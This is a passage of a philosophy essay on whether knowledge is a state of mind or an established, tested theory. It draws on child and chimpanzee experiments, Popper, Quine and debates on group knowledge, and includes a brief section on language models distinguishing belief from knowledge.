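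Nagel thinks the two groups really disagree, and don't just mean different things by "knowledge". They agree on the standard examples of knowing, such as seeing something in good conditions or remembering it. Some psychologists do write about the "accuracy of knowledge", which sounds odd if people can know only truths, since the accuracy would always be 100 per cent. But these psychologists are measuring how many of people's answers are right, and Nagel finds that they take more care when the difference matters.

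Nagel argues that philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether knowing is a state of mind because they disagree about whether knowledge or belief is the more basic concept. Most philosophers think knowing is a belief plus some facts about the world. Nagel compares this to homicide, which requires an intention to kill, a state of mind, but also requires a death, so it isn't a mental event. Psychologists generally think that people can recognise knowledge before they can recognise belief, and Williamson also takes knowledge to be the more basic concept.

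Knowledge could be more basic than belief even if everyone who knows something also believes it. Nagel argues that a monkey can recognise its own kind without being able to recognise mammals, although every monkey is a mammal. In the same way, a child might be able to tell who knows something without having any idea of belief.

Research has nevertheless concentrated on belief. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, and three philosophers replied that the best evidence would involve false beliefs. An animal that expects another to act on a false belief can't be relying only on its own view of where things are. For *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues searched Google Scholar in 2018 and found 7,930 results on tests of belief attribution but only 897 on tests of knowledge or ignorance.

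### What children and apes can do

Nagel describes an experiment from 1986 by Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner. Two children looked at a domino box with dominoes in it. One child left the room, and the other watched someone replace the dominoes with something else. The experimenter then asked the second child whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

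| Age | Does the other child know? | What will the other child say? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 6 |
| 4 | 81 | 44 |
| 5 | 88 | 76 |

Children are much better at telling whether someone knows something than at telling what that person believes. This suggests that they don't judge knowledge by first working out what the person believes and then checking whether it is true.

The first question may be easier because a child who guesses will be right half the time. The three-year-olds did worse than chance, which fits other evidence that young children credit people with too much knowledge. Nagel also points out that children still find false belief difficult when they only have to choose between two pictures of what the other person has in mind. According to Phillips and colleagues, most children pass tests of knowledge before tests of false belief, and researchers have found the same order in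 various groups, including deaf children, autistic children and children from non-Western cultures.

Children also say "know" before they say "think". In more than 200,000 remarks by English-speaking children up to age six, "know" was the main verb in 70 per cent of claims about what people know or think, and "think" in 26 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because "know" also appears in set phrases such as "Know what?", which don't attribute knowledge to anyone.

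It is less clear that young children track knowledge. At one stage they tend to say that a person who picked the box with the treat "knew" where the treat was, even if that person had no way of knowing. Nagel replies that the Romans' word *aurum* referred to gold even though they couldn't always tell gold from things that looked like it. Likewise, children can be talking about knowledge while making mistakes about who has it.

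Phillips and colleagues offer more direct evidence from children's responses to a story. Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, and puts it back in the red one. Children aged four to six often fail to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard, although his belief is true. They do much better when Maxi knows where the chocolate is. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the children are tracking knowledge and not merely true belief. But children would make the same mistake if they thought that anyone who misses the last move will look in the wrong place. Maxi may also still know where his chocolate is. If someone picks up your keys while you are out and puts them back, many people would say you still know where they are.

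The experiments on apes use competition for food, because a low-ranking chimpanzee won't challenge a dominant one. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) let a low-ranking chimpanzee watch people hide food while a dominant one either could or couldn't see where it went. They released both animals, giving the low-ranking one a short head start so that it couldn't simply react to its rival. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more readily if the dominant one hadn't seen where it was. If a different dominant animal replaced the one that had seen the food, the low-ranking chimpanzee no longer avoided the food.

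Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested whether chimpanzees take account of a rival's false belief. In one condition, the rival saw where the food ended up. In the other two, while the rival was away, someone either moved the food or took it out and put it back in the same place. Chimpanzees were more willing to go for the best food in these two conditions than in the first, but they made no distinction between the two. They seemed able to tell a rival who knew where the food was from one who didn't, but not a rival with a false belief from one who was merely ignorant.

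Some psychologists think that chimpanzees don't attribute any mental states. They may only have learned that a dominant animal will go for food that was recently in its line of sight. Nagel replies, following Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, that an equally simple rule would let chimpanzees pass the false-belief tests. The rule would be that a rival who was away when someone moved the food will go to where the food used to be. If chimpanzees rely on such rules, it is hard to see why they have learned only the first.

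This reply depended on apes failing tests of false belief, and the evidence has since become mixed. In 2016 Krupenye and colleagues gave great apes a test designed for human infants, which records where a subject looks in anticipation of what someone will do. The apes passed (Bugnyar 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*). Phillips and colleagues accept this as some evidence that apes understand false belief, but note that researchers still disagree about what such tests measure. The evidence from monkeys is more one-sided. Rhesus monkeys look longer when a person who saw where an object went reaches for the wrong box, as if this surprised them. If the object moved while the person was looking away, the monkeys look equally long whichever box she reaches for, and seem to have no expectation about where she will reach.

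### How fast adults decide

Adults can attribute both knowledge and belief, so the test for them is which takes longer. Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, had people read short stories and then judge, as quickly as they could, whether a sentence was true. In one story, Mira looks at Neptune through her telescope. There were three versions:

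- She uses an accurate book to find Neptune and recognises it.
- She ignores her books and happens to point the telescope at a bright dot, which is Neptune.
- She misreads her book and takes the dot for Mercury.

The sentence was either "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune".

Across two runs with about 700 participants, people took 2,508 milliseconds on average to judge "knows" correctly and 2,587 to judge "thinks". They should have been faster on "thinks" if they had to work out what Mira thinks before deciding what she knows. A group of 150 French speakers was also faster on knowing, at 2,565 milliseconds against 2,730. Word frequency doesn't seem to explain the difference, because "know that" is more common than "think that" in English, but "savoir que" is less common than "penser que" in French.

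The difference varied a lot between the versions. In the version where Mira mistakes Neptune for Mercury, the difference was only about 15 milliseconds, too small to be statistically reliable. In the version where she knows she is looking at Neptune, the difference may be due to wording, since it sounds strange to say that she *thinks* something she plainly knows. The researchers asked 537 other people how natural each sentence sounded, and the difference in this version disappeared once they took the ratings into account.

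Wording didn't explain the difference of about 180 milliseconds in the version where Mira has no idea what she is looking at. But someone who thinks that knowledge is belief plus other things can still explain it. Readers can reject "Mira knows" just by noticing that she has no grounds for thinking the dot is Neptune, but to reject "Mira thinks" they have to decide that she doesn't believe it, and she might have guessed. So the experiment counts against the idea that people always settle what someone believes before considering anything else, but not against every view on which our concept of knowledge includes the concept of belief.

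In *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, Westra finds the case that people attribute knowledge faster than belief convincing, but objects that Phillips and colleagues don't explain why. Nagel had already suggested an explanation. When you take someone to know things, you can use your own picture of the situation for both of you, perhaps leaving out what they haven't seen, but to attribute a false belief, you need a second picture that conflicts with your own.

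### Knowing without believing

*Knowing What You Don't Believe* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2010) found that people do say that someone knows a thing she doesn't believe. They should never say this if they attribute knowledge by first attributing belief. In one of the paper's stories, a version of Radford's quiz example, Kate has gone over the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times, but in the exam she isn't confident that she remembers it, decides to "just guess", and correctly writes 1603. Across all the stories, only 42 of 120 answers (35 per cent) said that the main character believed the fact in question, while a clear majority of another set of answers said that the character knew it. Each story showed the same pattern. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) supports this result with four further studies.

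Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked some people whether the characters *thought* the fact was so. In most of the stories, the answers were close to those for "believed", but in Kate's case they were closer to those for "knew". People may therefore deny that Kate believes the answer partly because the word "believe" can suggest conviction. As with Albert, one can also say that Kate believes the answer without realising it, which would explain why she writes 1603 rather than another year. In a later paper, *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel claim only that people like Kate know something without believing it, or at least without *determinately* believing it. The weaker claim allows that there may be no clear answer about what Kate believes.

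Work by John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter supports the same conclusion. They asked people whether a character in a story knew something, whether it was true, whether she thought it was true, whether she had good evidence for it, and whether she should base a decision on it. People's answers about whether it was true and whether she should act on it best predicted whether they said she knew it. Once the researchers controlled for the other answers, whether people said she thought it was true made no difference.

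### From attributing knowledge to having it

Nagel considers the objection to her argument that knowledge might not be a state of mind even if people naturally treat it as one. She answers that we should judge a way of understanding people by how well it predicts and explains what they do, and that attributing knowledge does this well. Suppose Janet has just put her phone in her bag. You can refuse to say she knows where it is by imagining thieves she hasn't noticed. But if you keep doing this, you will also have trouble saying what she believes, because you were assuming she believes what someone in her position would normally know.

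The Lincoln example raises another worry. If a thief takes the phone without Janet noticing, she stops knowing where it is, although nothing inside her has changed. Nagel compares this with how we expect objects to move. A thrown ball seems to carry its own inner push, but our expectations about its path take account of gravity. Similarly, a person's knowledge may seem to be inside her, although we work out what she knows partly from her surroundings.

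The comparison can also be used against Nagel. People predict fairly well where a ball will land while imagining an inner push that doesn't exist. So being able to predict people's behaviour by thinking of knowledge as a state of mind doesn't show that it is one. It makes the thesis more plausible, but an opponent can still say that belief and the surroundings explain the behaviour.

Other critics doubt that infants and animals attribute knowledge at all. Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler suggest that infants keep a record of who was present at which events. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill think that infants track what others have "registered", a simpler state than belief. Nagel replies in a blog post, *Factive verbs and factive mental states*, that a person can register only an event that really happened, so these infants are already attributing a state that people can have only toward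 truths. This seems right about registering, but an infant could keep an accurate record of who was present without thinking of anyone as having a mind.

Pierre Jacob makes a different criticism in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* He is replying to Jonathan Phillips and Aron Norby, who argued in 2019 that an animal can read minds if it can track what others know or don't know and keep this separate from its own view of the world. Suppose Anne puts a banana in a box while Sally is away. Anne can predict that Sally won't look there by leaving the banana out of the information she thinks Sally has. Jacob grants that this may be useful, but doubts that Sally's ignorance is a state of mind, since a stone doesn't represent the banana either. So an animal that tracks who is ignorant may not be tracking anyone's mental state.

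This is a serious problem for experiments that only compare informed rivals with ignorant ones, but less so for an experiment by Krachun and colleagues (2009), which *Knowledge before Belief* describes. Chimpanzees and bonobos could see that a human competitor was watching someone put food into one of two containers, but they couldn't see which one. When they later had to choose a container, they preferred the one the human reached for. They couldn't have done this by leaving a fact out of their own view of the situation, because they didn't have the fact. They seem to have treated the human as having information that they lacked. Phillips and colleagues think that we attribute knowledge mainly to work out whom to learn from.

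Two replies to *Knowledge before Belief* question whether knowledge is a single thing that comes before belief. In *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, Rakoczy and Proft (2022) answer "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge. Bender and Gatewood doubt that knowledge and belief are clearly separate, and argue that culture and language shape how the two are related.

### Can language models tell knowledge from belief?

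In *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues asked 24 language models similar questions about what people know and believe. In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4 per cent when it was false, often because it corrected the user instead of answering. Models did better when the false belief belonged to a third person, so the result depends partly on the question's wording.

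A model's score on such a test, good or bad, would not show whether the model itself knows anything. Someone can know a great deal and be bad at judging what others know. The three-year-olds in the domino experiment knew what was in the box because they had just seen it, but most of them couldn't say whether the other child knew. And a program could pass the belief test without knowing whether the belief is true, by following the rule that anyone who says he believes something does believe it.

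## Knowledge as an established theory

We say that doctors know how malaria spreads, but we also say that medicine knows it. Medicine still knows it if one doctor forgets. The theory account begins with what medicine knows rather than with any doctor's state of mind.

This reconstruction draws mainly on Karl Popper, W. V. Quine, John Dewey, Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd, not all of whom would have agreed with it.

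### Knowledge without a knower

Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, sorts what exists into three "worlds". The first contains physical objects, the second states of mind, and the third the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is talking about their own state of mind, but examiners who certify that a thesis is a contribution to knowledge are talking about the theories and arguments in it, whether or not anyone believes them.

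Popper claims that scientific knowledge is knowledge in the examiners' sense. Scientists often don't claim to know, or even to believe, the theories they work on. They guess which ideas are worth pursuing and then try to find out what is wrong with them. He describes the growth of knowledge as a cycle:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

People start with a problem (P₁), propose a tentative theory (TT), eliminate errors in it through criticism and experiment (EE), and arrive at new problems (P₂) that nobody planned. Popper thinks that philosophers who treat knowledge as well-founded belief can't explain why scientists try so hard to refute their own theories.

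This seems to underrate belief. Popper admits that a scientist's guess about what is worth pursuing is a belief, and someone running an experiment has to know, in the ordinary sense, what the instrument reads. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) makes the related criticism that Popper never reconciles the independence of knowledge with the creative role he gives to the people who criticise theories and eliminate their errors.

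Popper gives the example of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints to fifty decimal places. Libraries shelve the tables, but nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Each figure still expresses a piece of mathematics, and Popper counts it as objective knowledge. He requires only that somebody *could* decipher the book. He compares it to a wasps' nest, which is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left.

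Popper allows a machine to produce knowledge, but it doesn't follow that the machine knows anything, because objective knowledge has no knower. Objective knowledge also need not be true, since Popper's third world contains false theories as well as true ones. This doesn't bother him, because he thinks the meaning of the word "knowledge" is unimportant as long as we keep its different senses apart. But to ask whether a system knows a fact, we need to add a knower and decide whether knowledge must be true.

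### Why the theory has to hang together

Quine argued that experience tests claims together, not one at a time. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not where Newton's laws implied it should be. That prediction depended on both the laws and an assumption about which bodies were pulling on Uranus. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune in 1846 close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's laws were wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for the orbit. In both cases the observations showed that at least one of the claims behind the prediction was wrong, but not which one.

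Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, generalises this to everything we believe. In the version reprinted in *From a logical point of view*, he describes our beliefs, from facts of geography to the laws of physics and logic, as a "man-made fabric which impinges on experience only along the edges". When an experience contradicts what we expected, we can respond by revising any one of several beliefs further from the edge. Even logic is open to revision, since people have proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is either true or false.

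If Quine is right, eliminating errors is harder than Popper's diagram suggests, because when a test fails, we have to choose which claim to reject. A claim's standing would also depend partly on related claims. For example, nobody in 1846 could have tested the claim that Neptune pulls on Uranus without assuming a good deal of physics.

Quine is also less interested than Popper in describing the world behind the predictions. He calls science a tool for predicting future experience from past experience. He says that physical objects are posits that differ from Homer's gods only in degree, in that they help us make much better sense of what we see.

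### Warrant and maturity

Dewey adds a connection with action. He preferred to talk about "warranted assertibility" rather than truth. The reference entry *Warranted Assertibility* explains that an assertion is warranted if its grounds and consequences adequately justify it in the circumstances. Its grounds are the evidence for it, and its consequences include how reliably it guides people who act on it. For example, if a chart marks a safe channel into a harbour, the surveyor's measurements are grounds for the chart, and ships getting in without running aground are consequences.

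Popper's unread logarithm tables have never guided anybody, so he and Dewey disagree sharply on this point. They also disagree about truth. In *Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth* (1941), a reply to Bertrand Russell, Dewey offered warranted assertibility as a definition of knowledge in the sense in which only true beliefs are knowledge. The difficulty is that warrant, unlike truth, depends on the circumstances. A captain may have had every reason to assert that a channel was safe, even though a storm had shifted a sandbank into it the night before.

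Putnam and Boyd come from a later debate about whether the success of science shows that its theories are true. They are realists, who think our best theories describe things that really exist, including things nobody can observe. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) quotes Putnam's view of mature sciences, which Laudan thinks Putnam took from Boyd. On this view, the terms of a mature science typically refer to things that exist, such as electrons, and its laws are typically close to the truth. A new theory should also contain the laws of the old one as a limiting case, as relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's laws for things that move slowly. Putnam's best-known argument for realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

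For Putnam and Boyd, then, a mature theory is one that describes something real. Laudan complains that realists say little about what they mean by success, and suggests they must mean roughly that a theory makes correct predictions, lets people intervene effectively in nature, and passes a range of standard tests. These criteria are much easier to check than whether a theory is close to the truth.

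### A working definition

Putting these pieces together gives a first attempt at a definition. A system knows *p* if and only if:

1. it has *p* as part of a connected body of claims;
2. that body has survived tests it could have failed;
3. that body correctly predicts things beyond the cases on which people built it;
4. the system relies on that body in deciding what to do.

"System" covers a person, a group or a machine, without assuming that all of these can know things. The third condition mentions "people" only for convenience, since a machine might build a theory too.

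The first condition, which comes from Quine, is that a theory's claims are connected. For example, claims about Uranus's position, its mass and the law of gravity are linked, so a mistake in one creates problems for the others. An almanac's entries lack such links, so an error in Peru's population has no bearing on whether the figure for Portugal's wine exports is correct.

The second condition is that a theory has survived tests it could have failed, as general relativity did during the 1919 solar eclipse. The theory implied that light from a star would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc as it passed the edge of the Sun, roughly twice the figure derived from Newton's theory. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun, and their measurements favoured Einstein's prediction, though they could have contradicted it. A horoscope that predicts "a challenge at work this month" will probably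 be right, but it doesn't meet the condition because it is too vague for events to contradict it.

Dmitri Mendeleev's table of the known elements illustrates the third condition. The table had gaps, and in 1871 he predicted that an unknown element would fill the one below aluminium, with a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote that the sample was probably impure, and a purer one gave 5.9. He couldn't have found this error using a table that only summarised existing measurements.

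Satellite navigation is an example of the fourth. According to relativity, the clocks on GPS satellites should run about 38 millionths of a second a day faster than clocks on the ground. Engineers adjust for this, because otherwise the positions would drift by kilometres a day. They build on relativity rather than just mentioning it in their textbooks, and ships would end up in the wrong place if the theory were badly wrong.

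The definition doesn't mention belief. It also doesn't require that *p* be true, which will turn out to be a mistake.

### Libraries, forgotten papers and ships

The fourth condition requires a system that relies on the theory, so we need to specify what sort of thing can be a knower. Popper has two thought experiments meant to make knowers seem less important. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all our machines and tools, along with everything people have learned about making and using them, but the libraries and our ability to learn from books survive. Popper thinks civilisation could recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and he thinks recovery would take many thousands of years.

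Nobody in either world knows how to build a steam engine. As far as machines are concerned, the survivors' minds are the same, so the difference in what happens next must come from the books. Popper concludes that the contents of the books are real and, to some degree, independent of us.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a library of unread books is already knowledge. Suppose the catastrophe destroyed all crops, and only one world still had stores of seed. That world would eat again much sooner, but its seed wouldn't already be a crop. Popper's opponents can likewise say that the surviving books are a means of producing knowledge in their readers. On the working definition, the survivors don't know how to build a steam engine on the first day, because nothing they do relies on the theory in the books. They come to know how as they read and start building. So the theory account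 agrees with Popper that the books contain a theory, but denies that this is enough for anyone to know it.

Alexander Bird thinks that scientific knowledge has a knower, which can be the scientific community rather than any person in it. He asks in *When is There a Group that Knows?* whether the growth of scientific knowledge is the growth of something known by a social entity. Elsewhere he says that such an entity must produce claims, have mechanisms such as peer review that make those claims more likely to be true, and use the claims in its actions or further thinking. Jennifer Lackey, his main critic, interprets him as holding that the community knows *p* when it meets these conditions, *p* is true, and *p* is accessible to the members who need it.

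In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich defends Bird's view and describes the two cases that motivate it. Dr Q. is a recluse who discovers something, tells nobody, and dies with the results hidden away, so she knew it but the scientific community didn't. Dr N. publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, and after she dies everyone forgets it. According to Bird, the community still knows it, although no living person does, because anybody who needed it could look it up.

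Lackey objects that a community that knew Dr N.'s result could rationally act on it, but this community could not, because it acts through its members and none of them has heard of the result. If regulators approved a drug that is safe only because the result is true, they would be right by luck.

Povich replies that such regulators would be acting *in accordance with* the result, not *on* it. Likewise, you may know that a bridge is closed, forget it for the moment, and take another road for the view. For the community to act on Dr N.'s result, her paper would have to contribute to what it did. Povich imagines an automatic system that searches old papers for results that meet the community's standards and sends them to a second system, which recommends developing a drug. An official then clicks "approve" without having heard of Dr N. Povich thinks the community acts on something it knows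 in this case.

Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend a similar view with less far-fetched cases. Each member of a US Navy ship's navigation team has part of the information needed to determine the ship's position. They say that no one person knows the position, but the crew as a whole does, and the ship reaches its destination. They also discuss an example from Lackey in which 47 members of a United Nations commission enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times*, without any member of the commission being aware of it.

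Lackey argues that the commission doesn't know about the birth rate, since its members might well vote against funding that the figure would justify. Hiller and Randall answer that a vote is the wrong way to find out what the commission knows, just as asking a sailor for the ship's position is the wrong way to find out what the crew knows. If the members had agreed in advance that the commission's vote would automatically follow the computer's figure, the commission's knowledge would guide its action even though none of them knew the figure.

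Their version gives up the idea that a group knows whatever its members could look up, and the theory account has reason to do the same. Dr N.'s paper is like a diary entry that its owner never rereads. Even if the paper still belongs to science, which people certainly rely on, it isn't part of a theory merely because it is in the same library. No other claim depends on the forgotten result, and nobody would notice a conflict with it.

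Lackey's second version makes this clearer. In it, scientists come to believe that Dr N.'s result is false, say so at conferences, and approve drugs on that basis. Povich suggests that the old paper might undermine their belief, because its result is true, came from a reliable process and is easy to find. That may be a good reason for the scientists to change their minds, but it doesn't show that the community already knows the result it denies. By contrast, the community in Povich's automated example does seem to know the result, because the paper affects what the community does.

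Some philosophers would rather avoid positing collective knowers. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, thinks that they are a large commitment for little benefit, but also that removing the knower, as Popper does, cuts the link between knowledge and anyone who has it. She offers an account on which individual experts can know what a large collaboration has found out. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* takes a middle position, on which some group knowledge doesn't reduce to what members know but still depends entirely on facts about individuals.

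We can accept the theory account without choosing between these views, since an expert and her laboratory can both rely on the same theory. But the account does require that something rely on the theory.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance helps to explain what relying is. For Cohen, believing *p* is a disposition to feel that *p* is true when you consider the question. Accepting *p* is a policy of "including that proposition or rule among one's premisses" (quoted in *Mind and Supermind*) when deciding what to do or think in a particular context.

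People usually accept what they believe, but they can do one without the other. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when preparing the case, while privately believing he is guilty. Somebody afraid of flying may believe at every bump that the plane is going to crash, but still accept that it won't and make plans for the evening. We can decide what to accept, whereas belief is more or less involuntary.

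Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* asks whether scientific knowledge at its best is a passive feeling of belief or an active policy of acceptance. The second answer fits Popper's observation about scientists. Suppose a physicist has worked for years with a theory that still strikes her as absurd. She calculates with it, designs detectors on the assumption that it is right, and corrects students who misapply it. It would be odd to deny that she knows what the theory implies about the next experiment just because she never feels convinced.

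On Williamson's view, however, believing something includes being ready to rely on it. By that standard the physicist probably does believe the theory, whatever she feels. Even if she doesn't, her policy of relying on it looks like a state of mind, much as an intention does. So for individuals, Cohen's distinction shows that relying on a theory doesn't require a feeling of conviction, but it doesn't show that relying on one requires no mental state.

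Institutions are better examples of knowledge that began with somebody's state of mind but no longer depends on it. Suppose a hospital's software calculates doses from a formula for how quickly kidneys clear a drug. The committee that chose the formula has retired, and the nurses who use the software have never seen the formula. The hospital still includes it among its premises in Cohen's sense, since it uses the formula to decide every dose and would have to change its practice if the formula turned out to be wrong.

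Knowing a claim takes more than accepting it. The lawyer accepts her client's innocence because that is her job. Soter argues in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that when morality seems to give us reasons to believe something against the evidence, those reasons actually bear on whether to accept it. If people can accept claims for reasons unrelated to the evidence, then the tests and predictions in the definition must separate knowledge from everything else we act on. Accounts that define knowledge only by its role in action lack this way of telling them apart.

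### Theories that worked and were false

The most serious objection to the working definition is that many theories have met all its conditions and been false. In the nineteenth century, physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible substance called the aether. The wave theory implied, to the surprise of its opponents, that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The theory was coherent, it passed a test that it could easily have failed, it predicted something it had not been designed to explain, and physicists relied on it when they designed instruments. So the definition implies that they knew there was an aether, which is impossible, because there is no aether and nobody can know something false.

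Laudan lists twelve such theories, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours in medicine, the phlogiston theory of burning and the caloric theory of heat, which treated heat as a fluid. He says he could extend the list "ad nauseam", and guesses that for every successful theory whose terms we now think refer to something, there were half a dozen whose terms didn't. Some of these examples, such as the aether, are more convincing than others. Doctors relied on the humoral theory for centuries, but it led them to bleed their patients, so it is doubtful whether it ever passed a serious test.

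Realists sometimes reply that only mature sciences count, and that most of the list comes from immature ones. Laudan answers that realists tend to define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as limiting cases, which makes it true by definition that mature theories survive in this way. He adds that the aether belonged to physics, which Putnam says is mature if any science is. The working definition avoids the first problem because it defines maturity by tests, predictions and reliance, without mentioning later theories, but for the same reason it counts the aether theory as mature.

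One could give up the idea that knowledge has to be true, as Popper does for objective knowledge. Then physicists in 1850 knew that there was an aether, and we know that there isn't. But in that case people who were confident in 2016 that Clinton would win might also have known it, if they had been using a polling model with a good enough record. That isn't what anyone ordinarily means by knowing. It seems better to add a fifth condition:

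5. *p* is true.

This requires the particular claim to be true, not the whole theory. A physicist in 1850 could know that there would be a bright spot in the shadow, and how much light a pane of glass would reflect, while being wrong about the aether. An engineer who uses Newton's laws to calculate the load on a bridge to within one per cent can know that the load is within that range, even though the laws aren't exactly right.

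Realists have pursued a related idea on a larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that much of the debate is about whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. If the parts that produced a theory's successes are the ones that last, we can trust those parts of our current theories. Kyle Stanford (2003) objects that the main attempts to show this win only "Pyrrhic victories". He worries that we can identify the trustworthy parts of old theories by checking which ones we still accept, a test we can't apply to our own theories.

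The fifth condition doesn't solve that problem. It means that we probably don't know some of what we now think we know, and that we can't say which parts. Williamson accepts something similar about individuals, who can think they know something when they don't, and it would be strange if science never made the same mistake.

Truth alone isn't sufficient for knowledge, as another of Laudan's examples helps to show. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener correctly proposed that the continents move. For some thirty years his theory was strikingly unsuccessful, while geologists who denied that continents move sideways did well at explaining and predicting other things. The working definition implies that neither side knew whether the continents move, which seems correct. Wegener was right but didn't yet have an established theory, and his opponents were wrong.

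Adding truth brings back a problem that defeated the traditional definition. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly fit a simple formula, known as Bode's law. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, it fit too. The formula also implied that there was a body between Mars and Jupiter, at 2.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers organised a search, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi, working independently, found Ceres at almost exactly that distance. Neptune later turned out to be far from the distance the formula gave, and many astronomers now think the formula's successes were largely coincidence.

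If so, an astronomer in 1800 who inferred from Bode's law that a body orbited at 2.8 astronomical units was right by luck, much like Smith in Gettier's coin example. Yet the formula had survived a test, it predicted new cases, and people relied on it to decide where to look.

The best reply is that Bode's law wasn't part of a connected body of claims in the required sense. Nothing in the physics of the time explained it, and when it failed, astronomers could drop it without changing anything else. This reply doesn't rule out Gettier cases for the theory account, since a well-connected theory might still work by accident. But the more connections a theory has, the more coincidences that would take, so such cases should be rarer for mature theories than for single beliefs, which is an improvement on the traditional definition.

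### Knowing a telephone number

Another objection is that people know many facts that don't belong to any theory. You probably know your own telephone number, but no theory implies what its last digit is.

Quine meant his fabric of beliefs to include "the most casual matters of geography and history", so it can include your telephone number. You know that the digits are for calling a phone, that friends who dial them reach you, and that the phone company would have told you if it had changed them. If you had the last digit wrong, people would have trouble reaching you and you would soon hear about it. So your belief about the number is connected to many others, has passed a test every time somebody called, and lets you predict what will happen when somebody calls tomorrow.

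If a stranger gives you her phone number, you can know it under this definition even if you haven't tried it or heard anyone else test it. The definition requires tests of the body of claims, not of each claim separately. You have a lot of experience with people giving out their numbers, so you know roughly when they tend to make mistakes or lie.

This reply makes "established theory" too broad. If ordinary beliefs about phones count as one, so does nearly everything a normal adult believes, and the requirement excludes very little. But if a theory has to be something more like physics, you don't know your telephone number, which is absurd. The account therefore has to take the looser reading and accept that the interesting part of the requirement is that beliefs be connected to one another. Someone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany differs from someone who can only supply the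 word "Berlin" when asked, because the first person can also tell you where to find the German parliament and would be puzzled to hear that the government sits in Hamburg. Researchers can test a language model for connections of this kind.

But it isn't obvious that the second person knows nothing. A child who has memorized a list of capitals without knowing what a capital is seems to know something, perhaps only that "Berlin" is the right answer. This can count as knowledge on the theory account, since she has a simple theory about what her teacher will accept. The account has more difficulty with an adult who has forgotten all but one fact about a country. She understands that fact, and it would be harsh to say that she doesn't know it because she has forgotten the rest.

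### Infants and animals

A baby seems to know that her mother is in the room, and a low-ranking chimpanzee seems to know where the food is, but neither has anything one would normally call a theory.

Popper distinguishes two senses of "knowledge". Subjective knowledge consists of inborn dispositions to act and the ways experience has modified them, and animals have plenty of it. Objective knowledge needs a language in which somebody can state a theory and argue about it. Popper thinks his cycle of problems, tentative solutions and errors applies to both animals and scientists, but an animal tests its expectations by acting on them and may die if they are badly wrong, whereas a scientist can reject a mistaken theory and survive.

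This distinction is reasonable, but it means that the theory account doesn't describe all knowledge. According to Popper, the chimpanzee does know where the food is, but in a sense that the theory account doesn't cover.

One could instead stretch the account to cover the chimpanzee. It expects food to stay where somebody put it, expects a rival who saw the food to go for it, and changes its plans accordingly. These expectations are connected, they work in new situations, and the animal relies on them. Experience could have proved them wrong and mostly hasn't. They aren't claims stated in sentences, but the definition might not require sentences, and a brain could presumably have connected expectations without words for them.

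The stretched version works better for the chimpanzee than for the newborn baby who recognises her mother's voice. It also makes a theory harder to distinguish from a state of mind, because the chimpanzee's expectations are in its head, and nobody has written them down or reviewed them. Williamson's account seems more natural for simple perceptual knowledge like this. The chimpanzee sees that the food is behind the barrier, and seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it. The theory account can count this as knowledge only if "theory" is used so loosely that it no longer has much to do with the theories Popper found in libraries.

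## Knowledge as what guides action

A chimpanzee that has seen where the food is uses what it saw to decide where to go. It may have no theory about food, but we would naturally say it knows where the food is, perhaps just because it can act on that fact. The theory account already requires a system to rely on what it knows, along with conditions about tests, predictions and connections between claims. A simpler account would keep only the requirement of reliance, so that knowing something would just mean being able to act on it.

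This would make it easier to say what machines know, since we can watch what a robot does without first settling whether it has a mind. But philosophers who connect knowledge with action disagree about how close the connection is, and not all of them think that guiding action is all there is to knowing.

### Knowing and being able

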